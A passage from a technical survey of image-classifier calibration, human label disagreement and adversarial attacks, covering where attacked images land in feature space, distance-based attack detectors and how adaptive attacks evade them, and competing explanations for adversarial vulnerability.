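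A classifier with calibrated probabilities can use them to decide when to abstain, meaning that it gives no answer or passes the input to a person. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. Answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the top class, so the classifier should answer only if p is greater than 1 − c. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.8. Raising the threshold usually makes the classifier's answers more accurate, but it answers fewer inputs.

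At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier in the table abstains on the drawing and the blurred photograph and correctly labels the hairless cat, but it also labels the teapot as a cat. Adjusting the temperature cannot reliably fix this error, because the pictures used to set it normally all come from known classes. A second rule could reject any input that is too far from every prototype. A distance limit of 4 would exclude the teapot and keep the hairless cat, but a limit of 2.2 would exclude both. The more varied a category's real members are, the harder it is to choose a limit that excludes inputs from outside the category without also excluding unusual members.

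The adversarial images that Su and colleagues studied landed near the mean of the wrong class. Neither rule would catch such an image, because it has a high probability and is close to a prototype.

### Labels that record human disagreement

Standard training labels do not record whether a picture was hard to classify. A picture that 60 percent of people call a cat and 40 percent call a dog gets the label "cat", and the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 1. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) instead used the full distribution of people's answers as the label. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, consists of the same judgments that Battleday and colleagues used to compare prototype and exemplar models. Each of 2,571 people sorted 200 photographs, with an obvious picture every 20 trials to check their attention.

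With these labels, the loss for an image becomes

L = −Σ_c p_human(c) · log p_network(c)

For the example picture, a network that assigns 0.99 to cat and 0.01 to dog has a loss of about 1.85, while one that assigns 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to dog has a loss of about 0.67, the lowest possible. Training now pushes a network to divide its probability the way people divide their answers.

People agreed on most of the photographs. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the images accounted for most of the uncertainty. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) calculated a label-uncertainty score from the same answers, and it was below 0.1 for more than 80 percent of the images. As classifiers became more accurate, the images they still got wrong had higher scores on average, so the remaining errors tend to involve images that people also find uncertain.

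The dataset does not separate ambiguous pictures from degraded ones. Peterson and colleagues chose small images partly because low resolution makes people's answers vary. Many of the disagreements would probably disappear if people saw the original photographs at full size.

In the first experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on 9,000 of the images at a time, using either ordinary labels or the human distributions. They then tested the networks on several sets of new images, including ImageNet-Far, which replaces the familiar animals with related ones, such as deer with gazelles and horses with zebras. The table gives the averages.

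| Test images | Measure | Ordinary labels | Human distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Loss | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | Accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-Far | Loss | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly for every design on every test set. The loss fell much more, because the networks trained on human distributions were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This makes them better suited to a rule that abstains when the probability is low. Peterson and colleagues did not compare the networks' probabilities with the share of correct answers, so these results are only indirect evidence of better calibration.

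A second experiment tested whether the benefit came from human judgments or just from spreading probability over several classes. The networks first trained on 50,000 images with ordinary labels, then on the CIFAR-10H images with different kinds of labels. For a network design called VGG, the loss measured against people's answers to unseen images was 0.54 after further training with ordinary labels and 0.47 with mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. The loss was 0.42 when all pictures of a class had the same average human distribution, and 0.34 when each picture had its own. The judgments therefore contain information about individual pictures, beyond people's general tendency to confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. When Peterson and colleagues measured VGG's loss against the ordinary labels instead, the human distributions gave no advantage (0.21, compared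 with 0.20).

The title's claim about robustness is harder to support. The researchers attacked the networks from the second experiment by changing each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. With a single-step attack, training on human distributions improved accuracy for five of the eight designs, in the best case from 17 to 29 percent. Accuracy fell slightly for two and stayed the same for one. With PGD, accuracy dropped to 0 percent for networks trained on ordinary labels and to 1 percent for those trained on human distributions. The loss rose more slowly in the second group, which Peterson and colleagues take to mean that the attack needs more effort. But a less confident network has a lower loss on its errors in any case, and the attack still changed nearly every answer.

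### Images made on a network's boundary

Studies using CIFAR-10H start with pictures that people label differently and test whether networks can learn to be uncertain about them. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead created images of handwritten digits on the decision boundaries of neural networks and asked people what they saw.

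A diffusion model, a network that gradually turns random noise into a picture, generated the images. In one version, a classifier steered each step towards an image for which it would assign equal probability to two digits, such as 3 and 7. In the other, two classifiers steered the steps towards an image that one would confidently classify as a 3 and the other as a 7. The diffusion model kept the results looking like handwriting. Without it, images on a boundary are often too noisy for people to recognise anything in them.

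Of the 400 participants, 154 failed the attention checks. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, which form a dataset called variMNIST. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if the two intended digits together received at least 80 percent of the answers and each received at least 10 percent. They counted it as biased if the two digits together reached 80 percent but one received less than 10 percent. Successful and biased images together made up close to 80 percent of the total. People's answers varied noticeably for more than half the images.

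The 80 percent figure counts biased images as well as those that divided people. The threshold for success is also low. Each image received about six answers on average, so if five people answered "3" and one answered "7", the image counted as successful rather than biased. Some of those single answers may have been slips.

Wei and colleagues also used the images to test whether a network's uncertainty matches people's. They measured both with entropy, which is zero when all the probability (or all the answers) falls on one digit and rises as it spreads across more digits. For VGG, the rank correlation between the network's entropy and people's was only 0.08. So a network's boundary can be a good place to find images that divide people, even if the network's probabilities hardly indicate which ones will. The method selected images that were difficult for classifiers, and leaving out the easy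 ones may have reduced the correlation.

After training on some of the human answers, VGG reached a correlation of 0.74 on images it had not trained on. Across the classifiers, this training improved the prediction of individual answers by about 20 percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person, and helped for 241 of the 246 participants. People seem to differ consistently, then, in where they draw the line between two digits. Wei and colleagues then used these personal models to design images meant to sway two people towards different answers.

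Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions*, applied a similar method to faces that a classifier placed between two of six emotions, such as anger and fear. They kept 22,450 answers from 66 people about 1,678 images, about 13 per image. They required a more even split for an image to count as successful, with each of the two emotions receiving more than a quarter of the answers, but the two together needed only 60 percent. Successful and biased images again made up nearly 80 percent of the total. Participants saw each face for only a fifth of a second, so some of the disagreement may reflect the short viewing time rather than ambiguity in the faces.

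## How a small perturbation moves an input to another category's prototype

A picture near a decision boundary needs only a slight change to switch class. Adversarial attacks also work on pictures that people find unambiguous, such as a sharp photograph of a truck, and often move them well past the boundary.

### One attacked image, layer by layer

An adversarial attack hardly moves an image in pixel space. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. The distance from an attacked image to its original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset.

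The first layers of a network respond to the original and perturbed versions of an image in much the same way. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) tested Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, with an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. In the first layer, 94 percent of the units (single elements of a layer) active for at least one version were active for both. This share fell to 85 percent in the third layer, 70 percent in the fifth and 39 percent in the last hidden layer.

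According to *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022), attacked images approach the wrong class only in the later layers, while their distance from the original class grows slowly. Even before the attack, the wrong class tended to be closer to the image than the other classes were.

By the last hidden layer the image has moved a long way, and in a particular direction. Suppose the correct class is y and the wrong one is z. If the feature vector h shifts by Δ, the lead of z over y changes by

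(w_z − w_y) · Δ

Only the part of the shift along w_z − w_y changes this lead. Roth and colleagues found that PGD shifted the features much farther than random noise of about the same size did, and in a direction much better aligned with this difference between weight vectors.

In a collapsed network, this direction leads from one class mean to another. In the earlier example with three classes in a plane, the cat mean is (1, 0), the dog mean is (−0.5, 0.866) and the weight vectors equal the means. The most efficient direction for changing the classification from cat to dog is therefore (−1.5, 0.866), the step from the cat mean to the dog mean. A picture that starts at the cat mean and moves half of that step reaches (0.25, 0.433), where the cat and dog scores are equal.

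When Roth and colleagues gradually blended each original image into its attacked version, the label changed, on average, 43 percent of the way through. The rest of the perturbation moved the image deeper into the wrong class.

### Where attacked images land

An image that crosses a category boundary can end up near the new category's mean or far from it. In the three-class example, the dog region extends 60 degrees to either side of the dog mean, and an untargeted attack on a cat image succeeds if it moves the image anywhere outside the cat region. To measure where attacked images end up, Su and colleagues trained two standard networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the data, long enough for neural collapse to develop. They then ran ten PGD steps of 2/255 on the training images, limiting the total change to 8/255 per colour value. The attack reduced accuracy on these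 images from 100 percent to zero.

For comparison, random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, about as large as the perturbations, left the clusters almost as tight and as evenly spaced as before. The change in the features therefore comes from the choice of perturbation, not from its size.

After the attack, images with the same correct label no longer formed a cluster, and the averages of these groups had no regular arrangement. The order reappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the label the network now gave them. For instance, the average feature vector of the attacked images the network labelled "dog" pointed in nearly the same direction as the average for real dogs. The researchers named this effect "cluster leaping". They describe the angles they measured as small, and note that 0.2 radians is only 11.4 degrees. By comparison, clean class means in a ten-class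 network are about 96 degrees apart.

Untargeted attacks send many images to some classes and few to others, which makes the groups hard to compare. The researchers therefore also ran a targeted attack, aiming the images of each class at the next class in the list and those of the last class at the first. Every attack succeeded. The averages of the ten groups were again evenly spaced in angle and nearly lined up with the clean means of the target classes.

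The averages of the attacked groups matched the clean class means more closely in direction than in position. Their lengths differed, and the images within each group were more scattered than clean ones. For example, suppose a clean class mean has length 1 and an attacked image's feature vector points 11.4 degrees away from it. The vector is 0.20 from the mean if its length is also 1, but 0.56 away if its length is 1.5. A rule that rejects inputs far from every class mean might therefore catch some attacked images, even though their feature vectors point in almost the same direction as a prototype.

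The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) had earlier found that, on ImageNet, the features of attacked images were usually far from those of real images of the original class and closer to those of the target class. However, Su and colleagues' main results are for training images. New images are more scattered around the class means even before an attack, so they move less cleanly from one cluster to another.

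Su and colleagues also tested how much information about the correct category remains in the early layers. For each layer, they computed each category's mean from the clean training images, then assigned every attacked image to the category with the nearest mean. In the early layers of the ordinarily trained networks, this method was right about 40 percent of the time on both training and test images, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The complete network misclassified all the attacked training images.

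This does not make the early layers a defence. The attack aimed to change the network's final output, and nobody had tried to fool the early-layer classifier itself. An attacker who knew about it could compute a perturbation against it in the same way.

### Clusters in networks trained to resist attacks

Papyan and colleagues suggested that neural collapse helps a network withstand adversarial perturbations. The ordinary networks in this experiment showed neural collapse but still failed on every attacked image, so collapse is not enough to protect a network. Su and colleagues then examined networks trained with two defences to find out whether collapse is necessary.

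With adversarial training, the networks eventually classified all their training images correctly, clean or perturbed. The clean and perturbed images then formed clusters with the same class means, though the perturbed images were somewhat more scattered. During training, the angle between the clean and perturbed class means first grew and then shrank. At first, the networks had learned too little for attacks to change much. As clusters formed, attacks began to move images between them, and further training brought the perturbed images back to their own class. Assigning each perturbed training image to the nearest class mean then also gave the correct class.

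The second defence, called TRADES, trains on both versions of each image at once. Its loss is

L = −log p_y(x) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x̃) )

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image x. The second, weighted by β, which is 6 here, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities for x and for its perturbed version x̃. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.5 on the perturbed one. The first term is about 0.11 and the divergence is about 0.37, so the total loss is about 2.3, nearly all of it from the weighted divergence.

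Networks trained with TRADES did not collapse, even after both terms of the loss had fallen close to zero. The spread within classes was about ten times as large as with adversarial training, for both clean and perturbed images, and the class means did not become evenly spaced. A network can therefore learn to resist perturbations of its training images without gathering each class at one point.

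Neither defence was as successful on new images. On perturbed test images, the defended networks' accuracy was below 40 percent and the matching clusters disappeared. Adversarial training thus produces these clusters largely for images the network was trained on.

### Copying the features of another image

The attacks so far aim at a label, and the features move as a side effect. Sabour and colleagues aimed at the features directly. Their method takes a source image x, such as a photograph of a car, and a guide image g from another class, such as a photograph of a dog. It then searches for an image x′ that looks like the source but has the guide's features:

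minimise ‖h_k(x′) − h_k(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ

Here h_k(x) is the feature vector of x at layer k, and δ is the largest change allowed to any colour value. The researchers usually set δ to 10 out of 255, which made the changes hard to see, and no trace of the guide was visible.

Although the formula does not include classes, the predicted class usually changed along with the features. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, Caffenet assigned the altered image to the guide's class 95 percent of the time and never to the source's. Other networks assigned it to the guide's class in 97 to 100 percent of cases.

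The table gives the average distance remaining between the altered image and the guide, as a fraction of the original distance between the source and the guide. The researchers attacked each layer separately. The last column is for an untrained copy of the network with random weights.

| Largest change per colour value | Second convolutional layer | Last hidden layer | Last hidden layer, untrained |
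|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Features in the second layer are hard to copy within these limits, while those in the last hidden layer are easy. Copying also works on an untrained network, so Sabour and colleagues suggest that it may be partly due to the network's structure, and not only to what the network has learned about categories.

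They also tested whether the network's representations of the copies were unusual. In 71 percent of cases, the copy and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the real images around each guide, and the copies fitted it about as well as real images did. Images from the earlier label-changing attack did not fit in with their neighbours in this way. In the last hidden layer, the copies also shared only 12 percent of their active units with the source, compared with 39 percent for the label-changing attack.

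An attacker who copies features can therefore choose how typical the result will be. If the guide image is a central example of "dog", the altered car becomes one too in the last layers. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar method that steers an image towards any chosen feature vector at any layer, so the target could be a class mean instead of a real picture.

Copying can fail. With small pictures and handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise δ until parts of the guide became visible. The attack on the last hidden layer also often failed after Caffenet was trained further to recognise photographic styles.

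Because the method needs no class labels, it could in principle work on vision-language models such as CLIP, which also turn each picture into a feature vector. The target could be the features of another picture or of a caption. The Caffenet results don't establish how closely the perturbed picture's features would match that target, since the failures above indicate that success depends on the feature space. Su and colleagues' clusters are even harder to apply to these models, because a model that compares pictures with free text has no fixed list of class means.

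### Attacked images that score better than real ones

An attacked image often looks like a good example of its new class, although it should look like a poor one if the classifier's scores measured typicality. Roth and colleagues estimated each image's margin, its distance in pixel space to the nearest decision boundary, using a method that searches for the shortest route there. The average margin was 0.27 for the original images and 0.37 for the attacked ones. A truck that the network now labels "dog" may thus lie farther from a boundary than it did when the network labeled it "truck". A rule that abstains on inputs near a boundary would reject more original images than attacked ones.

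An image can get a high score from a classifier without resembling any object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a collection of images and keeps a changed image if it scores higher for some class than any earlier image. In one version, the algorithm changed pixels independently, which produced images that looked like television static. In the other, it changed a formula that draws regular patterns.

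For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, both static and regular patterns soon reached a median score of 99.99 percent, though none of the images looked like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median score across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was about 22 percent, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99 percent. With regular patterns, the median reached 88 percent after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's scores for real photographs.

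Many of the patterns contained features typical of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. These features were often repeated many times, and when the researchers erased some of the repeats, the score usually fell a little. Each repeat apparently added to the evidence for the class, even though the parts did not have to form one object.

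Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the size of the class regions. Training only has to separate the classes, so a region can be far larger than the part of it that real examples occupy. An image deep inside the region gets a high probability even if, like the teapot in the earlier example, it is far from every real member of the class. Nguyen and colleagues also followed the gradient to raise a class's probability, and obtained mostly unrecognisable images with scores of 99.99 percent.

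Training a network to put such images in a class of their own failed for LeNet and partly worked for AlexNet. In each of 15 rounds of retraining LeNet, evolution still produced new images that scored 99.99 percent, even when the new class made up a quarter of the training set. For AlexNet, adding 9,000 of the patterns lowered the median score of newly evolved ones from 88 to 12 percent. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the pattern generator. It also put 45 of 70 pictures from the same kind of generator into the new class, although people had chosen those pictures for their resemblance to real things.

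Images evolved for one network sometimes fooled another. GoogLeNet and AlexNet gave the same label to about a fifth of them, which suggests that the fragments are partly a property of the ImageNet data. Both networks are from the early years of deep learning, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about newer networks. But the large, partly empty regions remain in any network whose linear output layer divides up the whole feature space.

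### Detecting attacks by distance from the class mean

Since probability and margin fail to expose attacked images, a natural alternative is to measure how far an input is from the real members of its class. The best-known detector of this kind comes from Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

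M_c(h) = (h − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m_c)

Here m_c is the mean of class c, and Σ is a table of the variances and covariances of the features around their class means. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. An input 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, because real examples are rarely that far from their class mean along that feature. The detector takes the smallest distance to any class and flags the input if that distance is too large.

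*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports how well this works for a DenseNet. Each score in the table is the percent chance that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50. The third dataset contains photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
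| Single gradient step (FGSM) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Repeated steps, similar to PGD (BIM) | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Shortest path to a boundary (DeepFool) | 83.4 | 77.6 | 95.1 |
| Smallest successful change (CW) | 84.9 | 82.7 | 96.5 |

The high scores in the first two rows can be consistent with cluster leaping, because an attacked image can point towards a class mean and still be at an unusual distance from it. The detector can also measure distances in middle layers, where the image may not yet resemble its new class. The last two attacks make the smallest changes they can, which probably makes them harder to detect.

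A related detector, Sim-DNN, compares inputs with stored examples instead of class means. Soares, Angelov and Suri, in *Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks*, choose training images from the densest parts of each class as prototypes. The similarity of an input h to a prototype π is

S = 1 / (1 + ‖h − π‖²/σ²)

where σ² is the variance around the prototype. The system flags an input if its similarity is well below the running average of earlier inputs. It detected between 66 and 81 percent of attacked ImageNet pictures, depending on the attack. The weakest PGD perturbations, which people are least likely to see, were the hardest to detect.

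All these results assume an attacker who does not know about the detector, and Soares and colleagues did not test one who does. This matters because an attacker who knows about a detector can usually compute its score and include it in the search for a perturbation.

Roth and colleagues tested their detector against ordinary attacks and against attacks designed to evade it. The detector adds random noise to an image and records how the logits change. Noise tends to push an attacked image's features back towards the original class, while it pushes a normal image's features in no particular direction. With the largest of their CIFAR-10 networks, the detector caught 99.1 percent of PGD attacks and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of clean images. The researchers then computed each PGD step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the perturbation would survive the noise.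 Detection fell to 71.4 percent, and false alarms rose to 4.5 percent. The researchers designed this attack on their own detector, so a determined opponent might well do better. They also report that an earlier detector, which randomly switches off units, missed 98 percent of attacks designed to evade it.

Distance from the class mean has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues tested this by searching for images with the smallest possible Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. They got images that looked like random noise, and the classifier assigned them to that class.

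More recent evidence comes from *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies the reverse of the usual attack: images that change a great deal while the classifier's answer stays the same. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector flagged every one of them. The attack then added the detector's distance to its objective:

minimise L(x′, y) + λ · M(x′)

where L is the classifier's loss for the original label y and λ sets the weight of the distance. The new images escaped detection completely. They also escaped a second detector fitted to separate data, so the attacker only needs to know that a detector of this type is in use, and not its exact settings. The same approach defeated every detector in the study that describes the classes by means and covariances.

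The changes to those images had no upper limit, which gave the attack more freedom than a limit of 8/255 would. Sabour and colleagues' copies suggest that small perturbations leave enough freedom too, since changes of at most 10/255 removed 88 percent of the distance to a real image in the last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis detector is still a standard point of comparison. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares its own method with it and describes its premise as being that perturbations tend to push images away from natural data. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares it with a newer detector on five established attacks, including the four in the table. High scores in such comparisons apply to attackers who ignore the detector, because attackers can deliberately violate its premise by copying a real image's features.

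## Explanations of why small perturbations can change the category

An attack can move a picture from one class mean towards another without changing any colour value by more than 8/255. Researchers disagree about why such a small change is enough to change the category. Some attribute it to the large number of pixels, some to faint patterns in the training data, and others to the way a network fits many categories into few dimensions.

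### Many small changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes its logits directly from the pixels, with no layers in between. Let v be the dog weight vector minus the cat weight vector. A perturbation δ then changes dog's lead over cat by

v · δ = v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + … + v₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂

An attacker who knows v raises each colour value whose weight difference is positive by the full allowance and lowers each one whose weight difference is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive. If the weight differences have an average size of 0.05 and the allowance is 8/255, dog gains

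3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the terms cancel. When all the weight differences have the same size, the typical change is only √3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.09. Both perturbations alter every colour value by the same amount, but the aligned one has about 55 times the effect. If a picture's cat logit is 4 points above its dog logit, a two-class softmax gives cat a probability of 0.98. The random perturbation leaves that probability at about 0.98, while the aligned one lowers it to 0.31.

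*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) attributes this explanation to a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. Many deep networks act like linear functions over small distances, even though they are not linear overall. The gradient gives the attacker the local value of v.

Real networks are much more sensitive to aimed changes than to random ones. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For the median pair, they could successfully attack about 90 percent of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, with Euclidean lengths up to twice that of the smallest attack they had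 found. Only 0.17 percent of the images changed class at least once. The share rose to 2.6 percent when the random perturbations could be up to five times as long as the attack, and to 41 percent when they could be up to ten times as long.

Sutton and colleagues prove that, near a flat decision boundary, the chance that random noise pushes an input across the boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. A random perturbation of length r spreads over all n dimensions, so it typically moves the input only r/√n along the shortest route to the boundary. For an image with 3,072 colour values, noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary typically covers 18 percent of that distance.

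If the boundary were flat, the difference would be even larger than the experiment found. Noise of that length should cross a flat boundary less than once in 60 million tries, but for 41 percent of the images, 2,000 tries were enough to cross the real one. Real boundaries curve, and the attack may not have found the shortest route, so the calculation is at best a rough estimate of how rare such crossings are. The proofs also cover curved boundaries, under further assumptions. In practice, training on noisy images barely reduced the networks' vulnerability and made them much less accurate.

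High dimension explains why aimed changes work so much better than random ones, but it does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose the average cat and the average dog differ by 0.2 in every colour value, and the boundary lies halfway between them. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, cannot move the average cat across the boundary, because that takes a change of 0.1 in every value. This is true whether the picture has 12 colour values or 3,072, since each extra pixel adds evidence for the classifier as well as another place for the attacker to make changes. The attack works only if the classifier relies on differences smaller than the attacker's limit.

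### Predictive but fragile features

A classifier can be very accurate while relying on such small differences. Suppose the two averages differ by 0.04, so each colour value is on average 0.02 on the correct side of the halfway point. Suppose also that the values vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that uses one value identifies the animal correctly 51.6 percent of the time. If the variations are independent, adding up all 3,072 values raises this to 98.7 percent. An attacker who shifts each value by 8/255 moves its average from 0.02 on the correct side to 0.011 on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 10 percent.

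Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image collections are full of patterns like this. In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

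and it is robust if it stays useful after the worst perturbation the attacker may choose:

average of [ smallest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] > 0

The sum of colour values in the example is useful but not robust. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour features such as ears or a tail over equally predictive patterns that people cannot see.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labeled it with that class. A slightly altered photograph of a cat might be labeled "truck", which a person would consider a mistake. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

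One version used a random target class for each image. The other used the same target for every image of a given class, for example "dog" for all the cats. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test photographs. On CIFAR-10, guessing would score 10 percent.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, with random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
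| Attacked, with one fixed target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that had learned the visible shapes from the images in the last row would call every test cat a dog and score close to zero. The trained network did better, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of the target class. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0 and 33.4 percent.

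Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. Using a feature-copying method like that of Sabour and colleagues, they altered unrelated images to match the last-layer features that the training images have in an adversarially trained network. They then gave each altered image the label of the training image it was made to match. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability thus depends on the data as well as the training method.

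This resistance weakens sharply under larger perturbations. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the network trained on the "robust" pictures classified 42.2 percent of images correctly under attacks of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7 percent for an ordinary network. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0 percent, while the adversarially trained network reached 61.6 percent. Crawford and colleagues report that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) uses this gap to argue that robust features alone are not enough for a robust network. They disagree because their measurements suggest that the supposedly robust pictures still contain fragile features, which ordinary training picks up again.

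### Leaks and bugs

Another possible explanation for the relabelling experiment is that a perturbation towards "truck" adds a faint trace of something visibly truck-like, which a new network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that robust features can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy in the version with random targets. Most of the accuracy could still come from fragile features. The version with fixed targets is harder to explain this way, because a faint trace of the target class would have to outweigh the clearly visible shape of the original class.

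Another objection is that some attacks don't use any pattern in the data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that exploit a quirk of one network. The procedure searches for a change that makes that network choose the target class while a group of similarly trained networks keeps the original answer. Crawford and colleagues repeated the procedure and trained new networks on the resulting images with the target labels. These networks correctly classified only 11.3 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs when the targets were random and 7.8 percent when they were fixed, so they had learned nothing from the perturbations that applied to ordinary photographs.

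These "bugs" are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training, 86 percent of the bugs went back to the original label, whereas ordinary attacked images kept their wrong label 95 percent of the time.

To find out how common bugs are among ordinary attacks, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, but from different random starting weights. They measured how much each attack changed the four networks' average output, as a fraction of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. When attacks could change each colour value by at most 1/255, 64 percent of the successful ones produced less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 40 percent at 3/255, 15 percent at 5/255 and 0.2 percent at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Bugs therefore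 matter mostly for very small perturbations, and nearly every successful attack at the usual limit alters something that the other networks also rely on.

The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its weights shift slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64 to 28 percent. The average perturbation needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013 under this method, but adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

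Ilyas and colleagues accept that bugs exist, but they claim that a network will remain vulnerable as long as it uses fragile features, whatever other weaknesses it has. Given the objections, their explanation still applies to a large share of attacks, but not to all of them.

### Errors or patterns that people cannot see

It seems odd to call a network's reliance on a fragile feature a mistake if that feature helps to classify new photographs. The philosopher Buckner (2020) addresses this problem in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*. He reviews evidence that networks may detect features that are "predictively useful, though inscrutable to humans", and argues that understanding these features requires a theory of artefacts. An artefact is a pattern produced by the instrument or procedure rather than by the thing under study, such as lens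 flare in a photograph.

The relabelling experiment does not show whether a fragile feature comes from the objects themselves or from how the photographs were collected. It rules out chance patterns in the training set, because the features also work on test images, but those images come from the same collection. If most of the boat photographs came from one type of camera, a trace of its sensor would predict "boat" in both sets but fail on photographs from another camera. A pattern caused by light reflecting off wet hulls would still work on those photographs. Both patterns could be equally invisible to people and equally easy to attack.

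The title of an earlier version of the article, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recalls a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds not examined before that date. Many rules likewise fit a set of labelled photographs, and accuracy on similar photographs cannot show which rules will hold elsewhere.

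A fragile feature can still be a real pattern, so whether to remove it depends on what the classifier is for. Buckner lists brain imaging, the search for planets around other stars and the prediction of protein shapes among the uses of deep learning. In such fields, a reliable pattern that people cannot see might be a discovery, and training a network to ignore it would waste information. Someone who wants a classifier to agree with people has a reason to remove the pattern even if it is real.

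Buckner also discusses the idea that networks are too sensitive to fine detail. If so, removing noise from a picture or rotating it should defeat an attack. Buckner reports that this worked against some early perturbations, but that researchers soon found attacks that survived it. This may be because small transformations undo most bugs but leave most ordinary attacks intact, as Crawford and colleagues found.

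### Overlapping directions

According to the superposition account, a network that stores more features or classes than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles, so a change along one direction also affects others. An attacker can exploit these side effects.

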